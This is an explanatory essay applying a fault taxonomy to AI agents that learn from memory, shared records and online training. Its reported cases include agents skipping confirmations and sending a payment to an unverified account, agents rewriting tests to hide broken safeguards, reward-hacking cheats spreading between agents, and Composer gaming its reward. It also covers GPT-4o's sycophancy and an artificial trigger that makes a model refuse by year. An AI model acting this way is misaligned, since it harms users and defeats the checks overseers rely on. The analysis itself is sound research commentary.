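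A more practical description comes from Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. They treat an agent as four changeable components, $\theta = (\mathcal{M}, mem, \mathcal{T}, \mathcal{W})$, which are the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow. After each task, a rule $f$ uses the record of what happened, $\tau$, and the feedback, $r$, to produce the next version of the agent:

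$$\theta' = f(\theta, \tau, r).$$

Learning that changes the weights alters $\mathcal{M}$, but an agent's behaviour can also change a great deal while its weights stay the same. In one experiment, a coding agent worked through three rounds of ordinary programming tasks and saved the strategies it had found useful. Nobody had attacked the agent or asked it to relax its standards, but it refused only 54.4% of requests for harmful code with these strategies in its context, compared with 99.4% without them.

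### Inheriting drift from a conversation

Conversation history can redirect a model in the same way. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while a stream of messages urged them to favour companies with low emissions. The newer models kept to profit for all 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations, but an older one, GPT-4o-mini, drifted. The researchers then had the newer models continue from GPT-4o-mini's record of those 30 steps. This time Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted too. Only GPT-5.1 resisted drift in every version of the trading experiment. An acceptance test that starts from an empty history would have passed models that fail when they take over another model's work.

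In a longer version of the experiment, most of the models recognised that profit was now the aim and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the low-emission shares that GPT-4o-mini had bought. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions required the agent to use its whole budget. One could equally say that the models had the right goal but had inherited a bad portfolio. An agent's past mistakes can persist in the world it acts on as well as in its context.

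### Notes from harmless work

GPT-4o-mini's record already contained bad decisions. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) asked whether problems can also start from a record that contains nothing bad. They had agents do one of 20 small coding tasks, such as deleting an old to-do file. The first time an agent asked for confirmation, the user answered with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The agent finished the task and wrote a note for future sessions.

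The researchers then loaded this note into a fresh session with a simulated task that had far higher stakes. In 200 of the 300 scenarios, something in the environment gave the agent a reason to ask the user before acting. In the other 100, no user was available, but an optional check would have revealed the problem. Other sessions had either no memory or the raw transcript of the chore instead of the note.

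Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took unsafe actions less than 1% of the time. With their own notes, the rate was 66–81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35–58% for Opus 4.7, depending on the set of scenarios. Sonnet 4.6 wrote in one note that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions and that the agent should just proceed. The agent sent a payment run of about $1.2 million to an unverified account in all ten trials with that note and in none without it.

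A second experiment used notes about a correct procedure. Over ten sessions, agents repaired out-of-date software tests. The code was right and locked against editing, so the proper repair was to update the test. Agents then faced 50 broken safeguards, in which the locked code was wrong and the failing test was right. An agent *masks* the defect if it changes the test so that it no longer detects the defect. One faulty permission check gave administrator rights to unknown users, and agents with notes usually masked it by rewriting the test to require that unknown users get those rights.

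The table gives the share of unsafe actions in everyday tasks where the agent should have asked the user, and the share of broken safeguards that the agent masked.

| Model | Unsafe: no memory | Unsafe: transcript | Unsafe: note | Masked: no memory | Masked: transcript | Masked: note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.4% | 34% | 79% | 11% | 45% | 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.6% | 23% | 58% | 12% | 9% | 77% |
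| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 14% | 39% | 3% | 1% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 17% | 16% | 5% | 1% | 41% |
| Fable 5 | 1.3% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 5% |

Fable 5, the strongest of these models, was barely affected. The same was true on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, because the tests contradict the specification. Notes from the test repairs raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%. Part of this resistance comes from the scoring, because Liang and colleagues counted any run that reached the message limit as honest. Among finished runs, Fable 5's rate rose from 22% to 34%. A safety filter also cut short 39% of its broken-safeguard sessions with notes.

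These rates don't measure how often such failures happen to real users, since the researchers scripted the chores and chose later tasks where the remembered rule wouldn't fit. The set-up may also have encouraged the agents to write sweeping rules, because a standing instruction told them to keep a note about the user "to help them in future sessions". Putting such an instruction into a product is a design decision, so a fault in it would also be a development fault.

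### Writing too broadly and acting too broadly

A remembered permission can become too wide when the agent writes it down or when the agent uses it. Liang and colleagues separate these with three sets of situations. Let $\operatorname{sc}(H)$ be the situations in which the original history $H$ justifies the permission, $\operatorname{sc}(m)$ those that the memory $m$ covers as written, and $\operatorname{sc}_{\pi}(m)$ those in which the agent $\pi$ actually acts on it. *Write-time overgeneralization* means that the note covers situations that the history does not:

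$$\operatorname{sc}(m) \setminus \operatorname{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset.$$

Suppose the agent acts on its memory in a situation $x$ outside $\operatorname{sc}(H)$. If $x$ is in $\operatorname{sc}(m)$, the agent is following an overbroad note. If $x$ is also outside $\operatorname{sc}(m)$, the agent has applied the memory more broadly than its wording allows, which is *read-time overgeneralization*.

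An agent that follows its notes literally can cause harm if it leaves out a condition when writing one. Suppose it shortens the harmless note "Skip confirmation when clearing scratch files" to "Skip confirmation". It will then do harm in every task where it should ask first. If a quarter of later tasks involve clearing scratch files and the rest need confirmation, the share of tasks in which the agent does harm rises from zero to 75%.

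A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the user's instruction, by an average of about two levels on a five-level scale. The scale ran from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. Better wording would not solve the problem, because notes in the lower and middle levels still led to unsafe actions in 79% of episodes, compared with 86% for the broadest. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote much narrower notes than the Claude models, but those notes still raised its rate of unsafe actions.

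Transcripts help tell the two routes apart. A transcript is an accurate record, so $\operatorname{sc}(m) = \operatorname{sc}(H)$ and any harm it causes must come from how the agent reads it. For Sonnet 4.6, transcripts alone raised unsafe actions from 0.4% to 34%. With the broken safeguards, however, transcripts had almost no effect on four of the five models while notes had a large effect, which suggests that the harm came from how the notes were written. Some of the gap between notes and transcripts may come from their form, since a short rule is easier to apply than a record of ten sessions.

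### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's context can also contain the work of other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using programming problems with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and report a problem they couldn't solve as specified. All the models had fixed weights, and most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

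Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code, in which code that had passed the visible tests was labelled "accepted". Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Copying fell from 96% to 68% with one added line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. When an AI reviewer assigned the labels, it rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated. Agents seem to have learned from the record both that cheating was permitted and how to do it, and they could still see the method after the permission was withdrawn.

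Vaid also examined the internal activity of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using a detector trained to recognise when the model had been told that cheating was allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (told that cheating was allowed), the model scored 0.49 when it saw an accepted cheat and 0.35 when it saw the same cheat without a label. Its internal activity had shifted part of the way towards its state under explicit permission, with no change to its weights.

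In networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours, one planted cheater was enough to make cheating spread. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. Warnings from honest agents held the overall cheating rate to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when those agents stayed silent. In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

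Agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, even though the record for that problem was empty, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of the difference disappeared (39% against 32%). Notes had a much larger effect in *The Memory Trap*, perhaps because those about test repair built up over ten sessions and described a procedure that had been correct.

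A way to cheat can also spread quickly through a shared store. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes a DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked together on 71 problems. They had solved 37 in just under an hour when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

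In the 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues, when one system fails to deliver correct service to another, the failure is an external fault for the receiving system. An accepted cheat is therefore an external operational fault for each agent that reads it, and the agent's readiness to copy it is the vulnerability that lets it do harm. Opus 5.5's results suggest that this readiness varies between models. Redwood Research suspects that training models as subagents, which work in teams for a shared reward, increases it. If so, the vulnerability is a development fault.

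If the system boundary includes the whole team, however, the cheat is an internal error from the start, and it passes from one component to the next. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, warns that safety in individual agents often doesn't carry over to groups, and that misalignment arising in context may be correlated across copies of a model. A record that every copy reads is another source of correlated failure.

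### Whether a stored note is an error or a fault

A system's state includes its stored information, so an overbroad note in an agent's memory is an error. Avižienis and colleagues would call it *latent* until somebody detects it. Its cause is a disposition to turn a passing remark into a standing rule. That disposition was already in the weights when the system was accepted, and the user's remark activated it.

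In the next session the same note acts as a fault. An investigator who asks why the agent skipped the check before a payment will arrive at the note and can reasonably stop there, because a fault is a judged cause. Which word fits depends on where the investigator draws the boundary:

| System boundary | The note is | Fault behind the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The weights alone | An input | The disposition, with the note as its activation pattern (development) |
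| One session | An external fault | The note (operational), which exploits a disposition to apply it too widely (development) |
| The agent over its whole period of use | An error | The disposition to write or apply rules too widely (development) |

There is a good case for calling each note a new operational fault. It arises during use, at a time that the logs record. No test before acceptance could have found it, because it did not exist yet. Two customers may have identical weights but different notes, and only one of them loses money. A note also resembles a configuration fault, which counts as operational.

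But a note that the agent wrote itself, after a reasonable request, does not fit well into the taxonomy as an operational fault. The taxonomy's internal operational faults are all cases of physical deterioration, and its other operational faults come from outside the system. The closest precedent is software aging, whose underlying flaw is a development fault. Counting every note as a separate fault would also give a product with a million users hundreds of thousands of faults and hide their common origin. Avižienis and colleagues call faults with a common cause *related faults*, and an engineer who listed the notes as faults would still have to look for that cause.

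The transcripts are the strongest evidence against the operational reading. A transcript of the chore contains no mistake, yet it made Sonnet 4.6 act unsafely in about a third of the everyday scenarios. If the fault has to be something wrong with the stored text, then no fault caused these failures.

A user's saying "you don't need to keep asking me" doesn't excuse an agent for skipping a check that it could have run by itself. Sonnet 4.6 skipped such checks in roughly two-thirds or more of the episodes in which it had a note. The user could be to blame when an agent doesn't interrupt them, since the remark can be read as a general permission.

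For notes like these, the development reading is stronger. The operational reading is right when the bad content comes from outside, for example when an attacker plants a note, a user writes a reckless permission into the memory by hand, or a teammate's cheat appears in a shared record. Even then, it is worth asking why the agent acted on that content.

### What deleting a note repairs

Deleting an overbroad note removes the error, and the agent's next session should go as it would have without the note. In *The Memory Trap*, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took an unsafe action in fewer than one in a hundred tasks when they had no memory, which suggests the rate to expect after the deletion. Engineers similarly restart conventional programs regularly to clear the effects of aging. Avižienis and colleagues call this *rejuvenation* and treat it as fault tolerance, since the underlying flaw stays in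 the program.

The disposition to write such notes also stays in the weights. After a single test-repair session, new notes led Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 to mask more than half of the broken safeguards. If an operator clears the memory every week, the agent may therefore be unsafe again by the next day.

Deletion doesn't reverse what the agent has already done, either. The payment has gone to the wrong account. The rewritten test is still in the code and passes only if unknown users have administrator rights, so it will fail when somebody fixes the permission check. A programmer who trusts the test may then undo the fix.

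The operator also has to find every copy of a cheat. Vaid's agents kept cheating on a new problem even though its shared record was empty, because the earlier cheat was still in their conversation. Clearing a shared record is therefore not enough while the conversation continues. Starting a fresh agent worked much better. Marking a cheat as rejected leaves it where other agents can read it, and Vaid does not settle whether removing it would stop the spread.

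Wiping the memory may also delete preferences that the user wants the agent to keep. Liang and colleagues propose storing each memory with its scope and having the agent ask the user before it does anything irreversible based on a remembered preference. These measures would contain the disposition. To remove it, the researchers suggest training models to preserve scope when they write notes and to treat remembered preferences as evidence, rather than as instructions, when the stakes are high. They also recommend judging any remedy by what agents do, since notes that look narrow can still cause harm. An acceptance test that begins with an empty memory covers only a user's first session, so testers would need to give the agent some harmless history first and then set it a task that the history does not fit.

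## Online learning when no version is final

An agent that saves notes changes what it will read later, but its weights stay as they were at acceptance. In *online learning*, the system also updates its weights from experience it gathers during use. Testers can examine only the version that exists at acceptance, so users soon work with later versions that no acceptance test has covered.

The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues counts maintenance as part of development and says that it involves an external agent, such as a repairman or a remote reload of software. A fault that enters through a weight update would seem to be a development fault if such an agent made the update, but a system that updates its own weights has no external agent. The taxonomy also allows the administrators who modify a system to be other systems, so a separate training program that updates a chatbot could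 count as an external maintainer, but the same program built into a robot could not.

Software engineers faced a similar problem with programs that reconfigure themselves when their surroundings change. Ghezzi argued in *The fading boundary between development time and run time* that verification has to continue while such software runs, using up-to-date models that engineers can check against the requirements. Ghezzi's examples are reliability and performance, which engineers can express as probabilities. A learned objective is harder to check this way because developers seldom have a formal statement of the right goal.

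### An agent that felled its own forest

Shah and colleagues built a small example of online learning called Tree Gridworld. An agent moves around a 10 × 10 grid that starts with ten trees, and it earns a reward of 1 for each tree it fells. New trees appear more often when more are standing. With $n$ trees left, the chance of a new one at each step is

$$r(n) = \max\left(r_{\min},\; 0.3 \times \frac{\ln(1+n)}{\ln 11}\right),$$

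where $r_{\min}$ is one in a million in the main experiment.

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 |
| 6 | 0.243 |
| 3 | 0.173 |
| 1 | 0.087 |
| 0 | 0.000001 |

The best policy is to fell fewer trees when they are scarce. Ignoring walking time, an agent that kept nine trees standing and felled each new one would earn about 0.29 per step. Felling all nine at once would earn 9 immediately, but after about 31 steps the agent would have lost more than that in future wood.

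In the experiment, the agent acts and learns in a world that never resets, with no separate training and test periods. At any step, its training data are all its past experience. Every later step is in effect a test, which then becomes training data.

At first the agent moves at random and rarely fells a tree, so the grid usually holds ten. Because the agent is so unskilled, getting better at felling always increases its reward, and its experience is equally consistent with the goals "fell trees sustainably" and "fell trees as fast as possible". As its skill grows, trees become scarce, but it keeps felling them even when only one to three are left. In most copies of the environment it fells them all, and its reward stays near zero for a long time. It learns to spare the last few trees only after this, and the forest then recovers. By the end it rarely fells a tree unless at least seven are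 standing.

Shah and colleagues classify the agent's behavior around its first peak in reward as goal misgeneralization, because the feedback was correct and the agent was able to cut down trees more slowly. The definition concerns new situations, so it applies even though the agent had never experienced the results of deforestation and its behavior could be called a beginner's mistake. The CoinRun agent had likewise never seen a coin in the middle of a level.

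The untrained version was the least dangerous to the forest, so an acceptance test for deforestation alone would have passed it. The results of testing any later version would have gone out of date quickly, because the agent fetched new weights every 128 steps.

The recovery depended on the tiny chance of regrowth on bare ground. When the researchers set that chance to zero, the agent still felled every tree, and nothing it learned afterwards could bring them back. The main experiment also made recovery easier by running the agent in 256 copies of the environment at once, while a system in use may have only one to learn from. Even if all 256 copies had been bare, a tree would have appeared in one of them about every 3,900 steps.

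### Dormant and active faults within one run

Unlike a frozen model, a system that learns during use can acquire a fault in its weights and activate it within one run. Suppose that, while ten trees are still standing, an update makes the agent willing to cut down the last three. That willingness is a dormant fault, and a nearly bare grid is its activation pattern. The agent may produce such a grid itself by cutting down more trees over the next few hundred steps, after several more updates.

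A fault can therefore be called dormant only in a particular version. Later updates may strengthen, weaken or remove the tendency before anything activates it. An investigator can't assume that the version that failed has the same fault as the version that first acquired it.

Shah and colleagues' measurements show how to check. They took the agent's policy at various points in the run and tried each one for 200 steps in grids with a chosen number of trees $n$, where every felled tree grew back at once. From the return $\rho_n$, the total reward in those steps, they calculated the policy's *affinity* for trees:

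$$a_n = \frac{\rho_n - \rho_n^{\text{random}}}{\rho_n^{\text{greedy}} - \rho_n^{\text{random}}}.$$

An agent that moves at random has an affinity of 0, and one that always goes for trees has an affinity of 1. Because the testers choose the number of trees, $n$, they could detect that a version was ready to fell the last trees even if it had never encountered a sparse grid. But they would need to know already that they should vary the number of trees.

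Such tests need saved versions of the agent's weights. By the end of the run the agent cuts trees sustainably, so an investigator who has only the final weights would find no sign of the tendency that destroyed the forest and might wrongly conclude that the weights had always been sound.

Avižienis and colleagues reserve "latent" for an error that nobody has detected, though people often use it for a dormant fault. The term can apply here if the system is the whole learner rather than one version. A bad objective in the weights is then a latent error, like an overbroad note in an agent's memory, and the fault is whatever caused the weights to encode it.

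### Tracing the fault to the learning procedure

The developers of an online learner deliver a learning procedure $L$ as well as a set of weights. It includes the starting weights, the reward, the rule for updating and any limits on what the system may try. If $h_t$ is the system's experience up to time $t$, the weights at that time are

$$\theta_t = L(h_t).$$

Suppose a system acquires a bad objective in its third year of use. One can argue that this objective is an error rather than a fault, and that the fault is the tendency of $L$ to turn experience like $h_t$ into such objectives. $L$ hasn't changed since acceptance, so it already had this tendency then. The system's experience activated the fault, which dates from development however late the objective appeared.

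This argument resembles the case for tracing an agent's overbroad notes to a disposition in its weights, but here it would make every learned fault a development fault. The label would then give no information about the fault. Whatever a system learns, $L$ was disposed to learn it from that experience. If strangers spend a month teaching a household robot to throw plates, the fault would be that $L$ allowed the robot to learn this. There is also no obvious reason to stop at $L$, since one could ask why its designers chose it.

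Some operational faults would remain, such as a failing memory chip that corrupts the stored weights. Among *learned* faults, though, the objection succeeds against the argument in this form, because the argument lacks a standard for judging $L$. Shah and colleagues acknowledge a theorem that is often taken to make complete robustness impossible, so a procedure can't be defective merely because it would learn the wrong thing from some conceivable history.

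The developers therefore need to specify a set $H$ of histories that the procedure must handle. If $G$ is the set of acceptable weights, then $L$ contains a development fault when

$$L(h) \notin G \quad \text{for some } h \in H.$$

When the bad weights come from a history outside $H$, that history is arguably an external operational fault. This keeps the distinction between development and operational faults, but makes it depend on what the developers promised.

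In Tree Gridworld, ordinary felling clearly belongs in $H$, because felling trees is the agent's job. A designer who knew how trees regrow could also have prevented the loss, for example by capping the number of trees the agent may fell until it had learned what happens when they are scarce. For goal misgeneralization in general, Shah and colleagues suggest keeping several interpretations that fit the data and deferring to a person when they conflict. "Fell sustainably" and "fell as fast as possible" conflict as soon as trees run low. However, a system that acts only when every interpretation agrees may be too cautious to be useful.

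Separating the procedure from the weights also helps with repair. An operator can remove the bad objective by restoring last week's weights, but $L$ may produce it again from similar experience. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about systems that use a learned model of their environment. It treats feedback and updating as a separate stage because errors can persist through updates.

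### What Tay learned from its users

Lessons that someone plants to mislead a system are the best candidates for histories outside $H$, but a company that puts a learning chatbot on a public network should expect some. For example, Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and other services in March 2016 and took it offline the same day after it posted racist messages. According to Fortune (2016), Tay was supposed to learn more about language as more people chatted with it, and pranksters began offensive conversations with it.

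Tay may not have learned much from its users. An analysis on the blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) found that users of the message board 4chan had pestered Tay for hours without corrupting it. Then somebody discovered that Tay would repeat any text after the words "repeat after me", and instructions appeared on the board five minutes later. The blogger first wrote that Tay had learned and reused this text, but withdrew the claim after finding no evidence of reuse.

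The AI Incident Database gives a contrary account, in which Tay took in some of the trolls' language and repeated it unprompted. Its example is Tay's reply that the comedian Ricky Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The blogger discussed the same reply and thought it was the ordinary nonsense of a program that combines phrases from a large body of text. One odd sentence can't settle whether Tay learned from the trolls, and Microsoft admitted only to a "critical oversight" that it did not explain.

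The blogger guessed, without access to the code, that programmers had written the repeat command as a fixed rule and forgotten to remove it. If so, Tay's worst posts involved no online learning. The command was a development fault, and the trolls' messages were external faults that exploited it.

A less famous chatbot is a better example of learning from abuse. The same blog quotes a developer whose bot began making racist remarks within a day or two of its launch. The logs linked the remarks to one particularly vitriolic user. The developer left the bot running, and after a few months of other conversations it was much less racist but still lapsed occasionally. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that later experience can weaken a learned fault without removing it.

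### A product that retrains every few hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor, has put online learning into products that programmers use every day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If $p$ is the chance that the programmer accepts, a suggestion is worth on average

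$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make one only when $p$ is above 25%. A model trained with this method made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

The method needs data from the version it is about to update. After each update, the existing data comes from an older version, so Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can update the model again. Releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours. Use is thus a step in training, and the two phases of the 2004 taxonomy overlap by design.

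Daily Dose of Data Science recounts that in March 2026 Cursor described a similar process for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that an improved version can reach users as often as every five hours. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then tests the new version and releases it if it finds no significant regressions.

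Every version of Composer that reaches users has therefore passed some tests, unlike the versions of the Tree Gridworld agent. But comparing each version with the last can miss a gradual decline. Suppose each version makes 1% fewer edits than its predecessor, and the tests flag only a drop of 2% or more. Every version would pass, but at one release every five hours, the model would make about 29% fewer edits after a week ($0.99^{33.6} \approx 0.71$). Testers could catch this by also comparing every version with a fixed older one.

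Jackson and colleagues report a real decline in editing and another case of reward hacking. Composer calls tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally left examples with invalid tool calls out of the training data, and Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. An example left out of training doesn't change the weights, so an invalid call worked like Tab's option of showing nothing, though nobody had intended it to. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

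Editing declined because Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right when a request is ambiguous, but the reward function never gave Composer an incentive to stop asking. Editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed and changed the reward.

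Both cases are goal misspecification because the feedback itself was wrong. They are also development faults by the standard for $L$, since ordinary programmers doing ordinary work clearly belong in $H$. The bad habits appeared during use, but they came from the code that turned users' responses into rewards.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training but also easier to detect, because real users want their work done and react when it isn't, whereas a simulated benchmark just records a higher score. This is plausible for broken tool calls, but less so for the clarifying questions. The company's own monitoring caught that problem, and a polite question may not annoy a user enough to produce a clear signal. Training in simulation doesn't prevent reward hacking either, as Cursor has also reported unexpected cases in the synthetic tasks it used to train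 Composer 2.5.

### Whether live data removes distribution shift

Cursor trains on live data mainly because simulations imitate a computer much better than they imitate the person using it. Jackson and colleagues write that real interactions eliminate this source of mismatch between training and use. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, the Cursor researcher Federico Cassano says realistic training also matters because the model can sometimes detect that an environment is fake, and it then tries tricks to earn a better reward there.

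Live data can close the gap between simulated and real users, but a model trained on it still learns from past use, which can differ from future use. Frequent updates reduce that difference, which helps with gradual change. But the Tree Gridworld agent learned entirely from the environment in which it acted and still destroyed the forest, because its growing skill created conditions that its past experience didn't cover.

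A model may also learn to treat the future differently from the past. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, built language models to show how training could leave such a distinction intact. They describe a model as a weighted mixture of fixed policies $\pi_i$, each with its own way of responding $y$ to a prompt $x$:

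$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x).$$

Reinforcement learning changes the shares $w_i$. Each share depends on an adjustable score $\eta_i$, and in an idealised version of the training that score changes at the rate

$$\dot{\eta}_i = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R}),$$

where $r_i$ is the policy's average reward on the training tasks and $\bar{R}$ is the average for the whole mixture. Policies that do better than average gain, and the rest lose. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that, unless all the policies earn the same, the share of every policy below the best shrinks towards zero. If several tie for best, any that starts with a larger share than another increases its lead. What a policy does outside the training tasks has no effect on $r_i$, so training can favour a policy that behaves badly everywhere else.

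The researchers tested this on Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, with easy multiple-choice questions. Every question appeared in two versions that differed only in a label, A or B. The researchers fine-tuned the model on example answers to teach it two policies. Under "Alice", the model answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, and under "Bob" it did the reverse. The model initially followed each policy about half the time. The researchers then trained it by reinforcement learning on A questions only, rewarding correct answers.

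Accuracy on A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on B fell from 0.40 to 0. The model had learned to answer as Alice almost every time. Training on B instead had the opposite effect, and the same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. Since the questions were identical apart from the label, the model can't have lost the knowledge it needed for B. The feedback was also correct, so this resembles goal misgeneralization, although refusing to answer doesn't really count as competently pursuing another goal.

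To imitate online training, the researchers replaced the labels with years from 2024 to 2027. They fine-tuned the model on a mix of three policies, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. These policies made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples, respectively. They then trained the model on questions from 2025, followed by questions from 2026.

| Stage | Most common policy | Its share | Accuracy on 2027 |
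|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | Answers up to 2024 | 78% | 0 |
| After training on 2025 | Answers up to 2025 | 81% | 0 |
| After training on 2026 | Answers up to 2026 | 96% | 0 |

Each round corrected the answers for the year it covered and left those for 2027 unchanged. The proof about ties probably explains why training on 2025 didn't immediately give the 2026 policy the largest share. Both policies answer 2025 questions correctly, so they receive the same reward, and the one that stopped at 2025 started with three times the share of the other.

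Barzdukas and colleagues acknowledge that their construction is artificial. They installed the refusals on purpose, used explicit labels as triggers, and don't expect natural failures to look much like this. The 2027 result is even weaker evidence about real systems, because none of the three policies answered 2027 questions, so training could not have favoured a better one. Adding a policy that answered questions from every year might not have helped. It would have tied with the 2026 policy on all the training data, and in the idealised model it could never have overtaken that policy from a smaller starting share.

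The experiment therefore can't show how often live training fails, but it refutes the idea that live training must remove distribution shift. A rule such as "behave well on anything up to the latest training year" agrees with the intended objective on all the data available to any update. The fault stays dormant through every test on past tasks, and its activation pattern moves forward a year with each update.

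In the experiment, training on a new year's questions stopped the refusals for that year. An online learner might likewise correct this kind of failure soon after it begins, if somebody notices and the harm is reversible. A user can ask a refused question again after the next update, but if an agent cut down the last tree in a forest with no regrowth, later training could not restore it. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest giving models fewer clues about the date in their tasks, which would make a rule based on the year harder to follow. This would not have helped the Tree Gridworld agent, because its failure depended on the number of trees, not the date.

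## Updates after release and real-world action before it

Many developers update their models less often than Cursor does. They release a frozen model and replace it weeks or months later with a further-trained version. Since Avižienis and colleagues count maintenance as development, each round of fine-tuning has its own development phase and ends with its own acceptance. Users think of these versions as one model, but an investigator who wants to know when a fault arose has to find the first version that contained it.

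This works well for faults that appear late. If an update makes a two-year-old product worse, the fault is a development fault of the new version, and the people who made the update are the ones to ask about it. Engineers who keep every version can also find the first bad one quickly. They test the version in the middle of the series, discard the half that can't contain the change, and repeat. Composer, with a release every five hours, would go through 144 versions in 30 days, and eight tests would be enough to find where a fault entered. The method is reliable only if a fault stays once it has entered, which is less certain for a learned tendency than for a wrong line of code.

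A bigger difficulty is that old test results may no longer hold after an update. Removing one fault can introduce another, so Avižienis and colleagues want engineers to repeat their checks after every correction, a step they call *nonregression verification*. In a conventional program, engineers can often work out which functions an edit affects and concentrate on those, but fine-tuning alters weights that the model uses for many unrelated tasks. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on the most upvoted answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Even these answers made the models behave worse on unrelated questions, though the most downvoted answers did more damage. In principle, then, engineers would need to repeat every test after every update. Old faults can also survive an update, as when Brown and Young's agents kept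 the goals they had learned first through a second stage of training.

Users may not know that a model has changed. The provider of an online model can replace it under the same name, so a company that tested the model in March may be relying on a different one in May.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into several of these problems when it updated GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to please people at the expense of helping them *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

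OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April update came about. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since launching it in May 2024. For each update, it tests many small changes separately, then combines them and evaluates the result. Training includes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. The April update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

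Changes that look harmless one at a time can together lead training to reward flattery over honesty. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4 points. Any one change leaves the honest reply ahead by 0.6, but all three together put it behind by 0.2. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that added the changes back one by one, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

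The combined model did go through tests before release:

| Check | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of skills and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts on the staff | Some found the behaviour "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations that could block a release | Mostly concerned harm by malicious users |
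| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI released the update despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was a poor check for this fault because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same kind of rating had helped train the model, so a bias towards flattery would raise both the reward in training and the score in the trial. Engineers would call this a common-mode failure, because the same weakness affected both the training and the test meant to check it.

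The fault is a development fault of the new version because it was in the weights when OpenAI accepted them. Ordinary conversation activated it within days. Avižienis and colleagues divide non-malicious human faults into mistakes, which are unintended actions, and bad decisions, which are intended actions whose harm people don't foresee. The choice of rewards fits the description of a bad decision. It was also goal misspecification rather than goal misgeneralization, since the feedback itself favoured the wrong answers. The result was a failure even if users liked it, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

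OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Avižienis and colleagues describe the same sequence in conventional software, where engineers often isolate a fault with a workaround before removing it.

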